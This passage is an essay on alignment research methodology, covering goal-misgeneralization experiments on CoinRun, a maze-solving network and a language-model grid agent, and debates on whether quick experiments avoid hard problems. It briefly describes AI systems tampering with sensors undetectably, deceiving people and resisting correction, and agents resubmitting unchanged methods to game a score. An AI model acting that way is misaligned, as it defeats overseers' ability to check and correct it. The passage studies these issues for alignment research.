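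The result should not change anyone's view of the search premise, because an agent with a habit of pressing right and jumping at obstacles would behave the same way as one that plans a route to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

### Does any behavior fit some goal?

The bottle cap raises a problem for every behavioral test. If some goal fits any behavior, finding one that fits CoinRun proves nothing. Langosco and colleagues answer with a measure that Laurent Orseau and others had proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of a path τ through a small grid. A "device" follows a fixed rule for each square, while an "agent" heads for a goal. Each explanation receives the average probability it gives to the path:

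p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over rules d

Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule in advance. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and the agent explanation still fits better on average.

An invented example shows how the comparison can favor one explanation over the other. Suppose someone walks 15 steps through a grid of 25 squares, never crossing the same square twice. If every rule is equally likely, the device explanation gives each step a probability of 1/4, and the whole path a probability of (1/4)¹⁵. The agent explanation gives the destination a probability of 1/25. If only one shortest path leads there, and an agent always takes it, the whole path also has a probability of 1/25. Using negative natural logarithms, where lower is better, the device explanation scores 20.8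 and the agent explanation 3.2. Explaining a bottle cap by its goal of acting like a bottle cap gives no such advantage, because a separate goal of that kind would be needed for every possible behavior.

Langosco and colleagues applied the measure to four kinds of path in a grid world:

| Behavior | Agent score | Device score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
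| Goal moved; goes to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The third row matters most for the objection because there the claim that the system pursues a goal is false. The answer still depends on which goals are on the list, and Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, which they did not score this way, the permeable wall is the better reply to the objection, because "run to the wall" was a definite prediction and it failed.

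The measure preserves a behavioral notion of goals, but it doesn't show whether a system searches. A table that lists the right move for every square would also pass as an agent because it produces the same paths, even though looking up a move involves essentially no search.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents on a task Hubinger proposed, in which a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks, which had 3.5 million weights. In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five region at the top right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

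Before publishing the results, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, invited readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Commenters gave probabilities from 0.5 to 80 percent that the network has a "single mesa objective" it plans over. Under Turner's own theory, shard theory, the network was more likely to have several goals that different situations activate.

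The team first examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the model accounted for the number of steps. This would be odd if the mouse were planning a route, because it has to go around walls.

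Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. In 11 of these channels, the team could see the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 11 percent of 200 cases. When the cheese was in different places, the move changed in 40 percent.

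They also set one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This causal intervention, a kind Marks didn't run on the XORs, shows that the network uses these channels. But the control was only partial. It was hard to steer the mouse to places far from its usual route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must contain other cheese-tracking circuits.

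Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. The channels could equally represent where the cheese appears to be, and a pure reflex toward cheese would respond to the edit in the same way. Another of their experiments favors this reading. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if no cheese were there, but adding it had no effect. If adding the vector had increased the desire for cheese, some decisions should have changed, whereas a second signal that cheese is present would add nothing for a network that already detects it. One person who submitted predictions had asked in advance for something less trivial than editing where the network perceives the cheese.

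How much the results should change a reader's mind depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose the results are four times as likely if the network has several context-dependent goals as if it plans over a single objective. The factor of four is invented, but the straight-line effect makes something like it reasonable. A reader who gave the single objective 80 percent should then drop to 50, and one who gave it 10 percent should drop to about 3. The reader at 0.5 percent has almost nothing to revise. Another commenter suggested writing down two predictions for each experiment, one in case a favored assumption holds and one in case it doesn't. If people had done so, they would have recorded the factor before the results came out.

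In the general 2019 argument, the search premise hardly changes, because the premise is only that training *sometimes* produces search. But the argument also relies on the assumption that a searching network has one objective to compare with the base objective. If a network's targets depend on the situation, there may be no single mesa-objective to check, and a developer would need to know which situations activate which target.

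### Is the network too small to have goals?

A sceptic can dismiss both experiments by arguing that a network this small has no goals in the sense people worry about. The objection is fair for the search premise, since neither experiment found any search. It is weaker against the ambiguity premise, because a coin that never moves makes two targets equivalent for a network of any size, although a larger network might be better at guessing which one the designer meant. The experimenter can at least try a bigger system, though what results from today's systems imply about future ones is a separate dispute.

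In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights. They drew grids as text and asked the model to reach a goal square one move at a time. They also review newer behavioral measures. A 2024 measure by MacDermott and others scores a system by how well some goal predicts what it does, and one by Everitt and others takes the system's abilities into account, so that a weak system isn't penalized for failing. Bellot and others proved that behavior reveals goals only imperfectly when a system's picture of the world is wrong. For example, a model that walks into a dead end may be trying to reach the goal but be mistaken about the grid's layout.

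In the behavioral part, rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. Langosco and colleagues had found the same weakness in a CoinRun-style agent. After training where keys were scarce and chests plentiful, it collected far more keys than it could use. The cause may be different in the language model, which has presumably learned from text that keys matter in games.

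Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to read the contents of each square from the model's activations, in order to recover its map of the grid. The network was right about 70 percent of the time. On grids where it was 76 percent accurate, a linear probe was 39 percent accurate. The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were but were poor on walls. For each move the model made, they worked out what would have been best on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures comes from inaccurate maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

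Some wrong moves will look right on a wrong map by chance, so this figure shouldn't be taken at face value. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead toward the goal, while in a maze only one does. Chance matches should therefore become rarer as walls are added, and the share did fall, from 88 to 37 percent. Maps with random errors of the same size would make a good control. The model's moves also matched the real grid more often than the decoded maps, at about 87 percent compared with 82.5 percent. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing a blurred location into a single square. Allowing several candidate squares raised the agreement, but it also gave each move more ways to count as right.

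They also tried to change the model's behavior by replacing activations. This worked only when they edited every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect. The study therefore gives modest support to those who want to look inside the model, mainly because it shows how someone relying on a behavioral score could mistake a bad map for a missing goal. It provides no causal evidence that the model uses the decoded map when it chooses its actions.

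The result bears even less on the 2019 argument, because the model received its goal in the prompt, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worried about goals that come from training. The relevant part is the useless key, which suggests that something learned in training can compete with the stated goal even in a model that understands the task, though the effect is weak, at 17 percent.

### Going back to the argument

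Writing down the argument's premises before the experiment and returning to them afterward can help researchers keep sight of the original question. For each premise, they record whether it has become more likely, less likely or neither, and whether its wording has changed. The wording check is easy to forget, but without it, a paper that finds a wrong "goal" in the behavioral sense can seem to confirm a claim about a "goal" in the mechanistic sense, although no experiment has connected the two.

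This also shows which experiment to run next. To test whether the maze network searches, one could wall off its usual route so that the only way to the cheese first leads away from both the cheese and the top-right corner. A network that compares whole routes should often find the detour, while one that relies on a pull toward that corner should get stuck. Finding the detour would not prove that the network searches, because a network can also learn habits for detours, but repeated failure would be evidence against search. The test needs no retraining and would take an afternoon.

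The search premise has changed for language-model agents because many current models write out their reasoning before they act, not because of any of these experiments. A model that lists three routes and picks the shortest is searching in an ordinary sense, and the prompt states the objective. It is still unclear whether the written comparison determines the action, and whether the model acts on the prompt's objective when training has taught it to favor keys.

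## When do quick experiments draw researchers away from the real difficulty?

The detour test would take an afternoon, and some alignment researchers think the field is in trouble because it prefers problems that suit such tests. They often tell the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth claims that most people in AI safety now search this way, which he calls streetlighting.

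Wentworth takes this claim as given in the essay, links to earlier posts that criticize particular research programs, and asks how the field got there. He blames partly the way the field keeps and loses people, and partly a habit of mind.

### Who stays and who leaves

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and produces some toy results. It is very hard to measure whether these results matter, but they are easy to see, so Bob continues and his funders keep paying him.

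An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people start, 50 on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 10 percent of those on the hard problem and 60 percent of those on the easy one get results, and everyone else leaves.

| | Left on the hard problem | Left on the easy problem | Share on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 5 | 30 | 86% |
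| After two years | 0.5 | 18 | 97% |

In Wentworth's model, most people work on easy problems whether or not those problems matter more. He grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones to work on. The model can therefore explain streetlighting if it is happening, but the fact that most people work on easy problems doesn't show that it is.

The model also applies to theoretical work, because a theorem about an easy question is just as tangible as a plot. Quick experiments on the hard problem might even help keep people on it. If such experiments raised the yearly chance of having something to show from 10 to 40 percent, eight people would still be working on the hard problem after two years.

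A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. If a hard problem is ten times as important as an easy one but fifty times less likely to yield anything, the easy one is the better choice. Wentworth would answer that an easy problem has almost no importance unless it is a plausible bottleneck to humanity's survival, and that no amount of tractability makes up for this. So the two disagree about which problems are important, and the selection model is not relevant to that question.

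The reviewer also wrote that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. But the reviewer agreed that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. Wentworth treats this as selection too, because a chief executive who wants to race ahead will adopt the views of whichever safety expert seems to permit it.

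### Turning away from a blank wall

Wentworth's other explanation is about a researcher he calls Carol, who is also reading about ELK. She notices that an AI system could tamper with its sensors so well that nobody would detect the problem, which would leave nothing to train against and no way to learn from failure. She wonders whether a solution could do without accurate sensors, but within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start and turns back to something easier.

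Wentworth expects a researcher who works on an easier version of the problem to justify that choice afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it, call the easier version useful progress, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she won't consider whether the choice is justified, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

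This account is hard to test, since any reason a researcher gives can count as a rationalization. Another reviewer dismissed it as armchair psychologizing. Some of the supposed excuses are also ordinary scientific method. A simplifying assumption becomes an evasion when nobody tries to remove it. Shai and Riechers simplified enormously when they trained a transformer on a three-state machine, but nobody would say they avoided the question of world models, because they went on to study a harder process and others went on to study real language models.

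The later history of truth probes fits Wentworth's description better. When the attempt to avoid human labels had problems, most researchers went back to labeled statements, which limited them to facts that people can already check.

A commenter under Wentworth's essay argued that Alice is the one who flinched, because she gave up on ELK over theoretical objections that only rule out a solution for the worst case. The commenter compared ELK to the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every map, but one may exist for a restricted class of maps. If researchers had treated debate as unsolvable, they would not have found that more persuasive debaters can lead judges to more truthful answers.

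A third reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful but disliked the assumption that researchers must always work backward from the big problem. Someone with good taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity. Dufay would be a good example from physics, since he had no larger problem in mind when he brought a piece of copal up to his gold leaf, though he also had no deadline.

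Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to find ways to approach problems that stop others. Riechers is a physicist, and he and Shai found a way to approach theirs with a network small enough to train in hours. If Wentworth is right about who can make progress, quick experiments may be one of the ways they make it.

### Is it faster to work without experiments?

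Paul Christiano, who led the original work on ELK, gave a different reason for starting with theory. In *My research methodology* (2021), he looks for a training method for which nobody can describe a plausible way it would produce an egregiously misaligned AI, meaning one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. As in the ELK work, he alternates between proposing a method and imagining how it fails. He prefers this because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to describe how it behaves in practice. He can also use extreme toy cases, and the results don't depend on guesses about what future AI will look like.

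One of Christiano's examples shows how quickly this can go. The proposal was to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that still predicts the data. In the failure story, the AI system simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions off the simulation, without using concepts a person would recognize. Christiano noticed that this story contradicts itself, because the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it. He repaired it by making the system's concepts alien instead of atomic, and the objection to the proposal stood. No experiment in 2021 could have produced this objection, because no such system existed.

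The method needs a rule for when a story is good enough. Rohin Shah asked about this in the comments, noting that people had raised an apparent counterexample to one of Christiano's earlier proposals years before he moved on to a new one. Christiano answered that he considers a story plausible until someone shows it isn't. This lenient standard is part of what makes the method fast.

Christiano wanted experiments as well as theory. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only empirical work would matter. He also thought experiments might turn up facts that nobody had thought to ask about. Some questions need a measurement, such as whether a safe training method costs 1.01 times as much as an unsafe one or 101 times. His point about speed is also weaker now, because AI agents can implement a small experiment in minutes, which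 is faster than most people can think of a good failure story.

Beren Millidge argued in 2022 that theory rarely makes progress without a steady supply of new data. An argument can continue in many ways at each step, and small errors accumulate. If each step is 95 percent reliable, for example, a chain of twenty steps is sound only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If a test after every five steps reliably catches any error, researchers can redo the faulty stretch and reach a sound conclusion after about 26 steps on average. Millidge expects a field without such tests to split into schools that refine their arguments against one another for decades.

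Millidge's main evidence is historical. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot began to explain the limits of such engines only in the early nineteenth century, and the full theory took until the 1870s. Millidge also gives cases where theory developed alongside practice or ahead of it, such as radio, nuclear weapons and early statistics. He credits only one major advance, general relativity, to reasoning alone.

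The cases support Millidge's claim that theory usually comes after practice. They are less relevant to a researcher who is stuck on a concept, because Newcomen was trying to build an engine, not to settle what heat is. Millidge also points out that the ancient Greeks could have done Gregor Mendel's breeding experiments with peas, which needed no modern technology. He uses this to show how weak unaided reasoning is, but it also shows that a simple and decisive experiment can go undone for two thousand years because nobody has thought of the right question.

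Another researcher made Millidge's point more bluntly in a discussion of interpretability, writing that almost all conceptual work with neither experiments nor proofs is "pretty doomed", with the partial exception of describing how AI could cause harm. The researcher asked for counterexamples, and later added that the comment had drawn many downvotes but no counterexamples. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, but the request is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks conceptual work should come entirely before experiments.

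### Are today's models the wrong thing to study?

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that experiments on language models provide almost no data about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as broadly capable as a human mind. The classic worries about AGI come from thinking about people, who plan, deceive and fight over small differences in values. Critics had pointed out that language models show no sign of a hidden planner. Ruthenis agreed, and concluded that language models are not the kind of system the worries are about. He compared studying them to studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a debate about moral philosophy against a human.

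Ruthenis also claimed that the same limits make language models safe and keep them from doing original science, so a developer who removes those limits also removes the safety, perhaps without noticing. Gillen describes making a similar mistake in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*. Gillen had reasoned that language models are useful without pursuing goals, which was roughly right at the time, but wrongly assumed this would stay true of models that can do research.

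The replies in 2023 were mostly about the word "almost". One commenter thought careful experiments on models with deliberately induced faults could give significant data. Ruthenis conceded that the essay's title might have been overstated and that current training does reveal something about how training pressures work. A proponent of shard theory objected to the comparison with people, arguing that an analogy is evidence only if both cases share the same cause, and that one could equally generalize from the fact that people tend to care about each other and haven't destroyed the world.

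Ruthenis named a result that would count against the argument. An AI system working on some larger task would have to run into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognize it, invent layers of new concepts to solve it, and finish the task. It would have to do such things routinely while remaining as safe as the language models of the time.

Much of this has since happened, at least in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) counts hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI since September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

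Defenders of the argument had anticipated this. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an essay from autumn 2025, predicted that language models could automate formal mathematics without being AGI, because they can draw on far more known theorems than a person can and so need fewer new ideas. On this view, the test is whether the models invent concepts. Alpöge's letter, partly reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, offers some evidence. Alpöge chose the starting point, a combination of two ideas from a simpler setting, but he describes Claude as far ahead near the end and credits it with a key step that he expects to astonish mathematicians.

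It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the models in general. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that many discoveries came from generic prompts, but that human expertise can go unnoticed in the choice of problem, the training and the checking. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) raises the possibility that the models' ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

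This uncertainty matters less for deciding what to study than it seems to. If the models of 2026 can do original research without pursuing goals of their own, Ruthenis was wrong that capability and danger have the same limit. If they can do original research and also pursue such goals, they are the kind of system the classic worries are about, and experiments on them provide the data that was missing. The argument holds only if their research isn't original in the relevant sense, and that has become much harder to maintain. Chen and colleagues caught agents resubmitting unchanged methods to get a better score. Those agents were not plotting a takeover, but they were doing alignment research while working toward something other than what the researchers wanted.

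The objection still applies to many quick experiments, because they rarely use the strongest models. Researchers with a budget of a few dollars use small open models, and the networks in the coin and cheese experiments were smaller still. The requirement of a shared cause is a good guide to which of these results will carry over to larger models. The cause of the ambiguity in CoinRun doesn't depend on the network's size, so that lesson should carry over, but the misplaced cut-off in Qwen3-0.6B disappeared in a larger model.

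tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), makes a more sweeping objection. Minds are large and interdependent, and many of their aspects are ones that nobody yet knows how to think about. Someone who talks only about tidy empirical or mathematical things will miss them. A researcher who studies a chess program and finds it too simple should consider the general conclusion that nothing short of a mind reveals much about minds.

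In the comments, tsvibt compares alignment to reaching the moon with ancient Greek technology. In this analogy, most current research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon as seen with the naked eye. Some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Experiments with "cheese vectors", such as those Mini and colleagues ran on the maze network, are like mixing random substances, which could someday lead to rocket fuel. Work on the mathematics of agents is like the slow development of calculus.

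By this comparison, the small experiments have some use but are too slow, and so is the theory. tsvibt thinks some other approach could be much faster, but doesn't know what it is. The post openly offers its advice without evidence, based on about ten years of trying. The advice is a reason to spend some time on questions that no experiment fits, but hardly to give up the existing experiments.

### Measuring something other than what one thinks

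Even with the right system, an experiment can measure the wrong quantity. A commenter made this point in a discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research. The commenter had wanted to know how long neurons take to reabsorb certain signaling molecules after releasing them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter believes the shorter figure is the time the molecules take to leave the gap between two neurons. The molecules leave mostly by drifting away, but the commenter thinks the researchers had assumed they leave mainly through reabsorption.

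Repeating the two measurements would not reveal the mistake, because both are reproducible. Someone who trusted only data would conclude that biology is messy and results depend on the method. Finding the mistake takes conceptual thinking, to recognize that one of the numbers doesn't measure what it is claimed to measure. The commenter expects that some well-regarded alignment experiments have the same flaw, but doesn't know which ones.

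At least two quick experiments draw researchers away from the real difficulty. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS) were meant to find what a model knows, but they detected the word "banana" inserted into its prompts instead. The fractal found in the activations of a transformer trained on the Mess3 process could not show whether the model represents beliefs or only next-token predictions.

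Carlsmith accepts that ordinary science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. Once someone suggests that the 1-millisecond figure measures drift, researchers can probably test the idea with an experiment, such as blocking reabsorption with a drug and seeing whether the figure changes. Einstein's work on relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because it made testable predictions.

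The commenter was not satisfied. When an AI system or a colleague points out a missing idea, one can usually verify that it is missing, but one cannot verify their claim that nothing is missing. This asymmetry applies to any experiment, however well chosen, and to any theory. It is a reason to show a design to people who disagree with it, but not a reason to avoid experiments.

Carlsmith's definition also helps show when an experiment risks streetlighting. A good operationalization makes part of a previously uncheckable question checkable, but the data can look just as convincing when a bad one has substituted a different question. The CoinRun experiments, for example, clearly showed how the agents behaved but not whether they used search.

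### How often has an experiment unblocked a theory?

Both sides rely on examples they chose. Millidge picked his from the history of science and doesn't count how many theories got stuck for lack of data, or how many experiments led nowhere. Wentworth's Alice, Bob and Carol are invented. The best-known quick experiments in alignment got that way because people learned something from them, and nobody has a reason to write up the ones that produced nothing.

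A list of successes is therefore weak evidence of the success rate. Suppose ten quick experiments have clearly changed a conceptual argument. If researchers ran 20 in total, half of them worked, and anyone with a conceptual problem should try one. If they ran 1,000, the rate is 1 percent. An experiment might still be worth trying at a few dollars each, but most of the researcher's time would go into experiments that change nothing.

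Kanke's study of 415 agent-run experiments comes closer to a count because it included the failures. But it measured whether the experiments were sound and informative, not whether they changed an argument about concepts.

Turner's request for predictions about the maze network suggests a way to get better data. Researchers could list the open conceptual disputes in alignment, record what each side believes, and randomly choose which disputes get a week of experiments. A year later, they would ask the same people what they believe now. The groups would be small and the opinions noisy, but this would be the first evidence that neither side had picked.

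### Telling a probe from an evasion

Soares (2022) offers the most practical test. He asks whether a plan would address the hard problem if it achieved what it set out to do, and he keeps this separate from whether it will succeed. By this standard, he praised Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, though he doubted it would succeed. He was much less impressed by plans to train AI systems to be truthful, because they seemed to him to assume that developers could already keep a highly capable system pursuing a chosen goal.

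Whether a plan addresses the hard problem depends on what one takes that problem to be. Soares thinks it is that a system's capabilities may suddenly extend to new areas while its good behavior doesn't. Someone who expects gradual change would accept many of the plans he rejects. Even so, researchers can consider the question in five minutes, and they will find it awkward to answer if they chose their experiment because the data were available.

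In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth describes signs that researchers are avoiding the hard parts of a problem, which are the obstacles that different ideas keep running into. If something looks fairly solvable, it probably isn't one of them. He is suspicious when researchers leave the hard part to a future AI system or say there is no time for it. He also counts treating a network as a black box in an experiment as a warning sign. By that standard, the CoinRun test shows more avoidance than the work on the maze network, although it produced the clearer result.

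Adam Shimi raised a case Wentworth had left out, in which the hard part is impossible. The useful step then is to try to prove the impossibility, since such a proof often shows how to restate the problem. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems about consistency worked roughly this way.

tsvibt recommends practice at breaking proposals, five or ten times as much as a newcomer would otherwise do. The proposals should cover a whole safe AI system, because with a single component it is easy to assume that some other component will handle the difficulty.

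People who favor experiments look for different signs. Adam Shai has said that turning an idea into a concrete experiment or model is one of the main ways to check it against reality, and that the burden is on those who reject the mainstream approach to show something better. Millidge looks for a new way to measure or produce the phenomenon, such as a deliberately misaligned model that is too weak to be dangerous. He sees a warning sign when a school of thought's arguments become more elaborate while nothing outside them changes.

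The experiment with a reporter trained on labels that miss one kind of tampering does fairly well on both lists. If it worked perfectly, it would settle part of the difficulty in ELK. It involves looking inside the network, and either result would surprise someone. But it tests the easy version of the problem, where people share the predictor's concepts. To go further, a researcher could train the predictor on an artificial world whose regularities people have no words for, and see whether the reporter still answers correctly.
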